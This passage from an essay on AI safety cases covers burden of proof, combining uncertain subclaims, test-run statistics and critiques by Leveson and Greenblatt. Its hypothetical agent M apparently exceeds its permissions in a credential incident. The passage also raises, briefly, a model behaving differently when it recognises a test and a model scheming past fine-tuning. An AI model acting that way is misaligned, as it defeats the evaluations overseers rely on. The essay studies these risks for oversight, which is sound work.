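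The formula compares only two options, but the company has others. It could postpone the decision while it collects more evidence, which would cost only part of *B*. It could also restrict M. If blocking access to stored credentials reduced *L* from $50 million to $5 million without much reducing *B*, the required probability would fall from 90.9% to 50%, which could help the developer's case more than extensive testing would.

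The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. In a catastrophe, the company would receive most of *B* while the public suffered most of *L*. A board that considered only its shareholders might use a ratio of 10 when the true ratio was 10,000. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with a government accountable to Parliament. The formula supports this view, at least for risks that extend well beyond the company.

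### Why the criminal standard is too weak for a catastrophe

Proof "beyond reasonable doubt", taken as 95% confidence that a system is safe, still leaves a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't. If companies deployed 20 systems that each barely met this standard, the chance that at least one was unsafe would be 64%, assuming independent errors. For a system with an *L*/*B* of 10,000, a one-in-twenty risk is about 500 times what the formula allows.

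Criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions because, as Weinstein points out, requiring 100% certainty would mean acquitting everyone. A wrongful conviction does terrible harm, mainly to one person and their family, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI could kill thousands of people who had no part in the decision.

This also limits the earlier advice that M's developer should leave no plausible explanation in which M is unsafe. That test is reasonable for an agent that could do moderate damage inside one company, but it is too weak if *L*/*B* is 10,000. Most people would call an explanation with a probability of one in 1,000 implausible, yet in this case that probability is ten times too high.

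The rule need not ban every powerful model, even if, as a developer may argue, nobody can show that an AI system is safe with 99.99% probability. The required probability depends on the ratio of *L* to *B*. A model that could greatly speed up medical research would have a large *B*, and safeguards can reduce *L*. If the ratio is still 10,000 after the developer has added every safeguard it can, and the evidence supports only 95%, the formula correctly requires the developer to wait.

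### A failure rate is not a level of confidence

Safety claims often contain a probability, such as the failure rate in "M exceeds its permissions in fewer than one task in 1,000." The board's confidence that the claim is true is a different number, and the two are easy to confuse because both may appear as percentages.

If the test runs are independent and representative of M's real work, 3,000 clean runs justify about 95% confidence that M's failure rate is below one in 1,000. They also justify 99% confidence that the rate is below about one in 650, since the same evidence supports a weaker claim with more confidence. Neither statement means that M is 99.9% likely to be safe.

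Confusing the claimed rate with the confidence in the claim is most dangerous when the claimed rate is tiny. Suppose a developer claims a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in a million, and the board is 95% confident that the claim is true. If the claim is false, perhaps because the model recognised that it was being tested, suppose the true chance is one in 100. The overall chance is then about 5% × 1/100, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the claimed rate.

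Changing the claim to one in a billion would barely affect this result, because nearly all the danger comes from the possibility that the claim is false. To reduce the danger, the developer would have to increase the board's confidence in the claim or limit the damage if it were wrong. A safety case should therefore state the claimed rate, the confidence in it and the likely consequences if it is false.

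### The British duty to do what is reasonably practicable

Compliance with British safety law depends mostly on whether an employer could have done more, rather than on a set probability that counts as "safe". The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else their work might endanger, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The usual interpretation of these words comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died in an underground roadway. Lord Justice Asquith said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The Coal Board lost because it had not shown this.

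Suppose a similar rule applied to M. Blocking its access to stored credentials would cost £150,000 a year in lost working time and would cut the yearly chance of a £50 million loss from 0.3% to 0.1%. On average, the block would prevent £100,000 in losses a year. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it, but a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so the developer would have to adopt it. *Edwards* gives no exact multiple. British nuclear inspectors have used factors of roughly two to ten, with higher factors for greater risks.

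American negligence law weighs costs more evenly. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) discusses a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court compared the cost of a receiver with that of the lost cargo and found a breach of duty. Kierans and colleagues conclude that American courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. So an AI company should not expect to escape blame by showing that its competitors test their models just as lightly.

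Section 40 of the 1974 Act also reverses part of the burden of proof. A prosecutor must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer failed to prevent a risk. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. In *R v. Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that this was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because employers know what precautions they could have taken. An AI developer similarly knows which safeguards its engineers proposed and why managers turned some down.

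Britain's Health and Safety Executive also uses upper limits on risk, because an activity may remain very dangerous after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. It generally regards a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable whatever the benefits. *Guardrails for growth* lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm as the first of ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

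### Who bears the burden in current AI proposals

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic was circulating in the US Congress. According to The Next Web's report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite a passage that would have overridden some state laws.

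California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. A developer therefore has something like a burden of production, but it does not have to persuade any official that its model is safe before releasing it.

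*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, would place more of the burden on developers. The ten gaps it identifies include a lack of safety evidence before release, independent checks on companies' claims, and powers to stop a deployment. The committee also recommends considering a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty alone would not settle who has to prove whether a developer breached it, so Parliament would need to add an equivalent of section 40 if it wanted developers to prove they had complied.

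| Law or proposal | Who has to persuade whom | Result if doubt remains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government has to persuade a court that the risk is imminent and catastrophic | The model stays available |
| SB 53 | Nobody has to persuade an official before release | The developer may release the model |
| *Guardrails for growth* | Developers would provide safety evidence before release | Depends on how Parliament defines the power to stop a release |
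| Section 40 (workplace safety) | The employer has to persuade the court that it could not reasonably have done more | The employer loses on that issue |

Moving the burden can matter more than changing the standard. Suppose *L*/*B* is 10,000. The formula would stop a release if the model's chance of being unsafe were above one in 10,001. If the government instead had to prove on the balance of probabilities that the model was unsafe, it could stop the release only if that chance were above one in two, about 5,000 times higher. The difference under Anthropic's draft might be smaller, because a court could decide that even a 1% chance of disaster was a "catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" would still make it hard to act against a danger that might take a year to appear.

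Britain has not yet decided who must prove that AI models are safe. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models with companies' voluntary cooperation, and *Guardrails for growth* points out that this does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree. In September, the same committee had asked in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) whether companies should decide for themselves if their models need independent testing. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), published an exchange from 30 November in which the Prime Minister called for "a new conversation about AI". According to Byrne, the Prime Minister's new principles for AI safety included many of those in the committee's report.

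### Should developers have to prove safety?

Developers hold most of the evidence, and who bears the burden of proof affects how much of it they collect. If the government has to prove danger, a developer may prefer not to run a test that could go badly, because the government would struggle to prove danger without the results. If the developer has to prove safety, a missing test counts against it, so M's developer would have a reason to find out whether M recognises tests. Kierans and colleagues add that AI companies disclose so little about their practices that outsiders struggle to verify their safety claims.

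Developers can also do more than anyone else to change a model. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another report from the UK Parliament, the Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. It argues that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it. A hospital that buys an AI system, for example, can control who uses it but cannot retrain it.

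A serious argument against requiring a safety case for every model is the work of reviewing harmless ones. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, the requirement would waste a great deal of work and delay 999 useful products. On Hay's approach of minimising total costs, it might then be cheaper for the government to challenge the few suspicious models. But that works only if officials can recognise a suspicious model from outside and the models they miss do limited damage, and neither condition is likely to hold for the most capable models. Lawmakers could limit the burden to those models, much as the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

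Singer and colleagues describe a different problem, which they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. A law that required developers to pass particular tests could easily entrench ineffective ones, since nobody yet knows which tests predict behaviour in use. A burden of proof doesn't have to specify any tests. A goal-based law, like Britain's for nuclear sites, would let developers choose them, so the evidence could improve without a new law.

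Developers could also meet the burden with paperwork. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge behind formal compliance. This risk is a reason to have independent, demanding reviewers. Moving the burden to the government would not solve the problem, because it would still depend on the developer for most of its evidence.

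The best argument for a rule like the one in Anthropic's draft is that it guards against abuse of power. A regulator that only has to remain unpersuaded could keep a model off the market to help a competitor or punish a political opponent. A court hearing would offer some protection. Lawmakers could provide that protection and still leave the burden of proof on the developer by requiring the regulator to give reasons and letting the developer appeal. The court would then ask whether the regulator had good grounds for its doubts, without requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe.

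One country's rules on who must prove safety cannot cover every model. *Guardrails for growth* notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. Britain could make a foreign company prove a model safe before selling it to British customers, but it could not stop the company from training the model or publishing its weights abroad. The committee therefore also wants an international convention on AI safety.

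Where a law does apply, Burger's point about correctable mistakes suggests that the standard of proof should depend on what the developer wants to do. In a one-month trial of M in one team, with no stored credentials and close monitoring, the possible loss might be no larger than the benefit, in which case the developer would only have to show that M was more likely safe than not. Publishing M's weights would be irreversible and could expose millions of people to harm, so the developer might have to show a 99.99% probability that M was safe.

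## Combining many uncertain steps into one level of confidence

A standard of proof applies to a whole claim, but courts and boards usually judge a case in parts. Suppose a cyclist sues a driver. She has to prove that the driver was careless and that the carelessness caused her injury, each on the balance of probabilities. The jury gives each element a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, so her claim as a whole is probably false even though she has proved each element.

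Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and it gets worse as elements are added. Schwartz and Sober (2017) calculate in *The Conjunction Problem* that three independent elements, each with a probability of 0.6, have a joint probability of only 0.216. On the same evidence, a jury would find for the claimant if it judged each element separately, but for the defendant if it judged the claim as a whole. Proposed solutions include changing the rules of probability, keeping probability out of the analysis of trials, and expecting the defendant to offer a story of innocence. L. Jonathan Cohen, who made the problem famous in 1977, preferred his Baconian probability, in which a combination of claims is as strong as its weakest part.

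Independence is often the wrong assumption. The joint probability of the cyclist's two elements is 0.6 if they are always both true or both false, but only 0.2 if they are never both false. The jury cannot work out the joint probability from the two 0.6s alone.

### Ten subclaims at 95%

If a safety case has ten independent subclaims, each 95% likely to be true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60.

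The developer can seldom show that its subclaims are independent, but it can still calculate a lower limit on the confidence that all of them are true. The doubt about a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. The probability that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, so the doubt about the ten subclaims together is at most 10 × 0.05, or 0.50, and the confidence that all ten are true is at least 0.50. This limit, called the sum-of-doubts bound, holds however the subclaims are related, although Barrett and colleagues write that it assumes independence.

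If ten subclaims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all ten are true can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. It is 0.50 only if no two subclaims are ever false together, so that each doubt is a separate way for the argument to fail. It is 0.95 if the subclaims can only be false all at once, because of a single shared cause.

The problem is less severe for safety cases than for courts in one respect. The cyclist loses if either element is false, because the law requires both for liability. But M may be safe even if one of the developer's subclaims is false, for example if the outside reviewers missed a fault that never causes harm. The joint probability is the chance that the whole argument is sound, and the chance that M is safe could be higher. However, the board can judge M only by the argument, so if the developer has other reasons to think M is safe, it should add them to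 the case.

Under this bound, the board would need an average confidence of 99.5% across the ten subclaims to be 95% confident that all of them are true. A potential catastrophe might require 99.99% confidence, which would allow an average doubt of no more than one in 100,000 per subclaim. Few judgements about an AI model's behaviour are anywhere near that certain.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's new method

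Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both the product method and the sum-of-doubts method for Assurance 2.0, but in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) they no longer recommend either for general use. Both methods give lower figures as an argument grows, almost regardless of its content. A developer who splits one vague claim into ten well-supported ones can therefore end up with a lower figure than a developer who leaves it vague.

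The first step in their new method is to identify why a claim has several subclaims, because each reason calls for a different calculation. The table uses their example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| How the subclaims are related | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All needed, and independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
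| Each builds on the one before | Product, judging each as if the earlier ones were true (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate part of the problem | Average, weighted by the size of each part (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.865 |
| One covers everything the others do | The highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Independent routes to the same claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The same three judgements give a confidence anywhere from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of row matters more than small changes in the inputs.

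The last row covers checking the same claim in two ways. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing makes the engineers 95% confident, and static analysis, in which a tool inspects the code without running it, makes them 90% confident. If the two methods are independent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, and the confidence is 99.5%. The engineers then multiply this by their confidence in a sideclaim, which states the conditions the step relies on, in this case that the methods are independent. If they are 90% confident of that, the result is just under 90%.

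That is lower than the 95% they had from testing alone, although a second check can hardly make the first one worse. When this happens, they should use the 95% instead of the combined figure.

The board could apply the same calculation to M. If the test runs (E1) leave a 10% doubt that M respects its permissions and the outside review (E2) leaves a 20% doubt, the combined doubt is 2%. But E1 and E2 would both fail if M detected that it was being tested. If the board gives that a 5% chance, its confidence falls from 98% to about 93%, and most of the remaining doubt comes from this shared weakness.

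Barrett and colleagues analysed part of the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, in which the developer claims that it would detect a new kind of attack and take its model offline within seven days. It must first detect the attack, then revise the safety case and then withdraw the model. With assumed confidences of 48%, 81% and 56% in these steps, the sum of doubts exceeds 100%, which leaves zero confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that multiplying the confidences, which gives about 22%, is exactly right here because each step presupposes the one before. Barrett and colleagues also included the sideclaims and found that each of the argument's seven parts would need a confidence of about 99.3% for the whole to reach 95%.

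The weighted average is the row most open to misuse. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, three groups of hazards carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and the engineers are 90%, 95% and 80% confident that they have dealt with them. The weighted average is 90.5%, which is the right figure if the system will meet only one of the three groups. But M will do every kind of work its engineers give it, and the top claim is false if M does serious harm in any kind of work. If these were confidences about three kinds of work, and they were independent, the chance that M behaves well in all three would be 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or 68%.

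The calculation for independent routes also leaves out what people believed beforehand. Suppose the engineers were already 90% confident that the program had no unreachable code. A static analysis that leaves them at 90% gives them no new evidence, so adding it to the tests should leave them at 95%, not 99.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby ask assessors to check how much each item of evidence changes their minds before calculating anything, which should catch the problem if assessors do it.

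### What 3,000 clean runs show

All the figures above are judgements. The 3,000 test runs give a count to calculate from, but the result is more modest than it may look.

If M took an unauthorised action in more than about 0.1% of runs, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so statisticians call 0.1% the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick approximation of this bound.

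A rate of 0.1% would still mean about 1,000 unauthorised actions in a million runs. The developer would need about three million clean runs to bring the bound down to one in a million. If a board began by treating every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after 3,000 clean runs it should give only an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean.

Few boards would start from such ignorance. If the board had good reason to give a 90% probability to M *never* taking an unauthorised action, it could expect a million clean runs with at least 90% probability. Bloomfield and Rushby mention this use of confidence, which together with a record of failure-free running can give worst-case estimates of long-term reliability. But the 90% has to come from somewhere other than the test count, such as an explanation of why M asks before it uses a new credential. (The credential incident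 has already ruled out "never" for minor lapses, so the board could only apply this to serious ones.)

The bound also assumes that the runs are independent and that the tests are representative. If the developer wrote 100 scenarios and ran each 30 times, and M does much the same thing each time it is given the same scenario, the 3,000 runs provide little more evidence than 100 would. The upper bound is then about 3%, or 30,000 failures in a million. The tests are representative if they have the same mix of tasks as M's real work and M behaves the same way in both. No number of clean runs can show that the tests are representative, and they are not if M behaves differently when it recognises a test.

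Real work is representative almost by definition, as long as the work stays the same. If M had completed 10,000 real tasks with only the one lapse in E5, the 95% upper bound on its rate of lapses would be about 0.05%. That is half the bound from the 3,000 clean tests, even though the record includes a failure. The developer would have to show that it would have noticed other lapses, but if it could, its logs might well support a better argument than its test results.

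### Gatecrashers and blue buses

Courts are wary of evidence that consists only of a count. In Cohen's best-known example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501, which is enough to meet the balance of probabilities standard. By the same reasoning, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

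In another example, a bus forces a driver off the road at night. She can say only that it was blue, and one company owns 80% of the blue buses in town. Most people think she should lose a suit against that company if this is her only evidence, although they would probably let her win if an eyewitness who is right 80% of the time identified the bus as the company's. The example comes from *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, in which Massachusetts's highest court ruled in 1945 that such evidence was not enough to put to a jury.

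Stefaniak and Urbaniak (2018), in *Varieties of Legal Probabilism*, count the gatecrasher and the conjunction problem among the main difficulties for legal probabilism, the view that probability theory can explain standards of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* credits Charles Nesson and Judith Jarvis Thomson, as well as Cohen, with devising puzzles of this kind. There are several explanations of why courts resist:

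- **Knowledge.** Krauss (2022), in *Statistical Evidence*, discusses the idea that a verdict requires knowledge, or at least full belief, and not only a high probability. Someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know before the draw that it will lose, however long the odds.
- **A connection to the facts.** The count at the rodeo would be almost the same whether or not this spectator had paid. An eyewitness who saw him climb the fence would probably have said something else if he hadn't.
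- **Incentives.** If people can lose in court because of what others did, they have less reason to obey the law themselves.
- **Missing evidence.** A claimant who offers only a market share may not have looked for anything better, such as the company's timetable.

Courts do sometimes accept statistical evidence, and Krauss also examines the criminal and civil settings in which it can suffice. In 1980, California's Supreme Court let a woman harmed by a drug her mother had taken seek damages from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because she could not find out which of them had made the pills.

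Most of this resistance is misplaced for a safety claim. The rodeo's organisers want to know what one man did on one afternoon, but M's board wants to know how often M will exceed its permissions. A count of how often M has done so is the natural evidence for that rate. Relying on the count also wouldn't be unjust to M.

Two of the explanations still apply. A developer might argue that 99% of agents like M have turned out safe. Like the count at the rodeo, that figure would be the same whether or not M was safe. A board that accepted it would also give the developer little reason to test M. The 3,000 runs are better evidence because M itself produced them, and a badly behaved M would usually have produced a different result. But this advantage disappears if M can recognise tests. The explanation based on missing evidence applies to any developer that has detailed logs but reports only totals.

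The philosopher Ross calls a case purely statistical when the only evidence for one of its essential claims is statistical. Checking each claim separately helps to find such gaps. Statistics can support the claim that M rarely misbehaves in tests, but the claim that the tests resemble M's real work needs another kind of evidence.

The board may also have to decide what happened on a single occasion, as in the blue bus case. Suppose a file was deleted from a server, the log is lost, and M did 80% of the work on that server that day. An 80% chance that M deleted the file is ample reason to suspend M for a day while engineers investigate, because a mistaken suspension does little harm. It would be a poor reason to record the deletion as M's and close the investigation, because the actual cause might then go unrepaired.

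### Putting numbers on a whole trial

Jay Kadane and David Schum charted all 395 items of evidence in the Sacco and Vanzetti case, then tried to calculate how strong the evidence was. Schum explains that no statistics exist for events that happened only once, so they had to judge each probability themselves. They based these judgements on ancillary evidence. For example, testimony that Lewis Pelser was under a workbench helped them estimate how likely he was to report seeing Sacco when Sacco wasn't there.

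Some invented figures show how their formula for Pelser works. Suppose Pelser would report seeing Sacco with probability 0.7 if Sacco was there and 0.2 if he wasn't. If Sacco fired the shots, he was certainly there, so the probability of the testimony is 0.7. If he didn't, suppose there is a 10% chance that he was there. The probability of the testimony is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.25, and the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.25, or 2.8. If Pelser's rate of false reports were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the ratio would rise to about 6. Even if he were a perfect witness, it could not exceed 10, because of the 10% chance that Sacco was there without firing the shots.

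A second witness, Wade, said only that he saw a man who looked like Sacco. If Pelser is fully credible, Wade's testimony adds nothing, because if Sacco was there, then so was someone who looked like him. Wade's testimony matters only to the extent that Pelser's is doubtful. Multiplying the two ratios as if the witnesses were independent would count some of the same evidence twice.

Kadane and Schum calculated how strong the evidence would be under several sets of assumptions, each representing what a reasonable person might believe, rather than settling on one probability of guilt. Schum reports that large changes to some assumptions barely affected the result, while tiny changes to others changed it greatly. This is frustrating for a jury but useful for investigators, because it identifies the questions most worth pursuing.

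Others have since built Bayesian networks of entire cases. Di Bello (2026), in *Events and Identity in Probabilistic Models of Legal Evidence*, describes three obstacles: the data are often missing, different analysts build different networks of the same case, and standard networks cannot easily express some ordinary inferences. His example is a fatal shooting in Connecticut in 2017. Video showed a man leaving a dark SUV near the victim's home and returning minutes later. Two people identified him as the defendant, Evans, who owned a similar car. The murder weapon turned up in a park, and Evans's phone connected to a cell tower near the park the day after the shooting.

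A simple network wrongly treats these as five independent signs of guilt. With illustrative likelihood ratios of 3, 5, 4, 2 and 2, the combined ratio of 240 raises a 1% probability of guilt to about 70%. But the phone's location means nothing unless the gun was found nearby, and the gun in the park doesn't point to Evans without the phone. The video is evidence of what someone did, and the identification is evidence of who that person was. Di Bello concludes that a network needs a richer language to combine these two kinds of inference.

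He also sets out the rule that a chain of inferences is never stronger than its weakest link. In M's case, one link runs from the log to the conclusion that M behaved well in the tests, and the next runs from that conclusion to the claim that M is safe. If an unsafe M would be half as likely as a safe one to behave well in the tests, E1 can at most double the odds that M is safe, even if the board is certain of the first link.

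Bloomfield and Rushby use a small network to look for weaknesses of this kind. It represents a program, its specification, and the oracle, which is whatever decides if a test has been passed. After a successful test, the program has a 99.49% probability of being correct, but their assumptions already put that probability at about 98.5% before any testing. An incorrect program would still pass 33% of the time, mostly because of the oracle. When they add a check that the specification is clear enough to test against, that figure falls to 13%. They admit that they made up the inputs, but the network still shows where to look for weaknesses, and M's developer could use the same method on the program that scored its 3,000 runs.

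### Asking language models for the numbers

Someone has to supply the inputs, and experts often disagree. Barrett and colleagues tried replacing the experts with language models in the Delphi method, where participants give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They used 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 roles such as futurist and economist. The copies went through up to five rounds, stopping early if their estimates were close enough.

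They first tried the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers became known after the model's training data ended. By their measure, the model was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecaster who knew nothing about the individual questions would be perfectly calibrated if they gave every question the same probability, equal to the share that turned out "yes".

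They then asked the model about eight doubts from the cyber safety case template, instead of asking it to rate the whole case. It gave seven of the doubts a probability between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the eighth, that a model might scheme and get round its fine-tuning. The answers varied little when the researchers repeated the procedure ten times.

Barrett and colleagues value this consistency because human estimates are hard to reproduce. But 50 copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement shows mainly that the model is consistent with itself. The range may also be narrow because the model gives about the same answer to any doubt that sounds plausible. Current models are far more capable, and a panel of different models and people, which Barrett and colleagues suggest, might do better. Its answers would still be hard to check,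 because a doubt about a safety case, unlike a forecasting question, may never have a recorded outcome.

### Methods that give implausible results

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 proposed methods of this sort to see whether any can be trusted. Five used Bayesian networks, six used theories that separate disbelief from lack of evidence, and one used weighted averages. Where a proposal had a suitable worked example, they changed it slightly and checked whether the result still made sense. They found counterexamples for all nine of these proposals. The other three had no suitable example to test.

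One method scored the safety of a system with 21 hazards at 0.801. When Graydon and Holloway discredited the evidence about one hazard almost completely, the score fell only to 0.765, because the good evidence about the others hid the problem. They then described 19 of the well-handled hazards as a single larger hazard, and the score dropped to 0.079 even though the system and the evidence had not changed.

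In another method's example, an engineer is 85% confident that the list of hazards is complete, and the calculated confidence in safety is 89.5%. Reducing the 85% to 0.1% lowers the result only to 86.4%. Someone who thinks the list is almost certainly incomplete could hardly be 86% confident that the system is safe. A third method scores a list of hazards by whether the people who compiled it worked independently, attended the right meetings and have a record of their competence. Two engineers whose records show a long history of incompetence would still get an excellent score, because the score doesn't depend on what the records show.

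Little evidence supported the proposals. Most offered only a single worked example with a plausible answer. One had an experiment with 31 students, but its designers used the same data to set up the method and to test it. Another had a survey in which 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, but this is only their opinion. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on such methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is better evidence.

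Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the counterexamples do not affect their own method, because they calculate nothing until reviewers have accepted every step of the argument as sound. Reviewers would reject a case with discredited evidence before anyone calculated an average. In the example about the list of hazards, their method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so a confidence of 85% gives a result of 76.5%, and a confidence near zero gives a result near zero.

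This answers the extreme examples better than the moderate ones. Reviewers have to decide how weak a subclaim can be before they reject it, and a subclaim that barely passes can still go unnoticed when it is averaged with 20 strong ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's report also contains worked examples but no trials. Graydon and Holloway suggested three tests for any method: whether different people get similar results from it, whether harmless changes to the argument leave the result unchanged, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test would take years for AI agents, but the developer of M could try the first two in a week by giving the same evidence to several teams.

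### A number or a reasoned judgement?

An alternative is to describe confidence in words. In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose marking every claim as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true only if the evidence consistently supports it, the interpretation of that evidence is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods are sound. If any necessary claim is uncertain, so is the top claim. Hafver and colleagues warn against turning these labels into probabilities, which would suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge supports.

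Under these rules, the top claim about M is uncertain because the interpretation of E1 is controversial and E4 comes from a source with an interest in the outcome. The label is fair, and the developer can act on the reasons given for it. But a case with one small gap would get the same label as a case with ten large ones, so the label doesn't help the board compare them. Hafver and colleagues have yet to test their method on real cases.

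Labels also hide the conjunction problem. If ten subclaims each meet all the criteria for "true", the top claim is labelled "true" as well. But if each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten were right could be as low as 50%, and the diagram would not show this. Words can also be ambiguous. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the American plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, which military advisers judged to have a "fair chance" of success. People interpreted the phrase differently, and the misunderstanding contributed to the invasion's failure.

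Precise figures can be just as misleading, as NASA's were before the Challenger disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use numbers mainly to compare arguments and decide where more work would be useful. For M, the developer should report numbers wherever it has counted something, such as clean runs or errors by the scoring program. For the rest, it should give reasons first, then a rough range, and say which subclaims would fail together.

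A rough range can be enough for a decision. Suppose again that M's case has ten subclaims at 95%, which gives a joint confidence between 50% and 95%. If the board requires 99.99%, the confidence is too low however the subclaims are related, so the board doesn't need to choose a formula. If it requires 90.9%, the answer depends on how far the doubts share a cause, so the board should ask about that before requesting more tests. The developer may object that 95% is too low for some subclaims, but it would then have to say which ones and why, and the board could judge those reasons directly.

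## Whether structured arguments improve judgement

Nearly every number and label in a safety case depends on someone's judgement. For M, most of the people making those judgements work for the developer and know which answer the company would like. The main practical objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. Even honest people who set out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook signs of danger.

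### Leveson's and Greenblatt's objections

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she argues that engineers already try to build safe systems and to convince themselves that they have succeeded, so safety specialists add something by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Specialists who write a safety case instead have the same aim as the engineers. She adds that they can nearly always find some argument and evidence for safety, so a regulator may learn little from a persuasive case.

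Leveson and other safety engineers discussed confirmation bias in a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. Leveson (2014) wrote that people who have to follow a set process avoid this bias because they do not choose what to show the regulator. Another participant later summarised her worry that regulators who work through a developer's argument start to think like the developer when they should act as adversaries. Ladkin (2014) asked why, if the bias is so serious, it does not affect the engineers who approve aircraft designs on the American regulator's behalf, many of whom work for manufacturers. That example became less reassuring after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, because Boeing staff had done much of the certification work.

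A set process would help with M if it required the developer to report every unauthorised action, because the board would then hear about the credential incident (E5) whatever the developer thought of it. Prescribing tests would help less, because nobody yet knows which tests a regulator should prescribe.

Some people who work with safety cases accept much of the criticism. Hobbs writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) that researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also call the risk credible, but they reject the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. This defence is weaker for AI developers, who have tended to write theirs at the end.

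Ryan Greenblatt has a similar worry about AI companies. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he argues that writing safety cases would have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers, because they would be trying to explain why a model is safe. He expects the effects to be worse because a company that could not make a good case would very likely proceed anyway, and would want the case to make the company look good.

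Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports. A risk report would collect the evidence for and against danger, including incidents, mistakes and employees' views, along with any risks that the evidence is too thin to rule out. It would not have to reach a conclusion about the level of risk. E5 would clearly belong in a risk report on M, whereas someone writing a safety case would have to work out where it fits in the argument.

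He also discusses an objection based on the burden of proof. Evidence about AI risk is likely to be sparse, and companies can avoid looking for evidence that would embarrass them. If nobody has found compelling evidence of danger, that sounds like permission to continue, even though the company's inability to show that its model is safe would sound like a reason to stop. Greenblatt agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects them to write bad safety cases and doubts that a bad case would provoke strong action. He suggests that a developer could include its safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. This seems the best arrangement, because the developer still has to make its argument and readers see the contrary evidence beside it.

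Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt has repeated an old debate among safety engineers. They say a good safety case already collects evidence about risks throughout development, and only a bad one becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves whatever the company has done. They are right about good safety cases, but Greenblatt predicts that AI companies will write bad ones.

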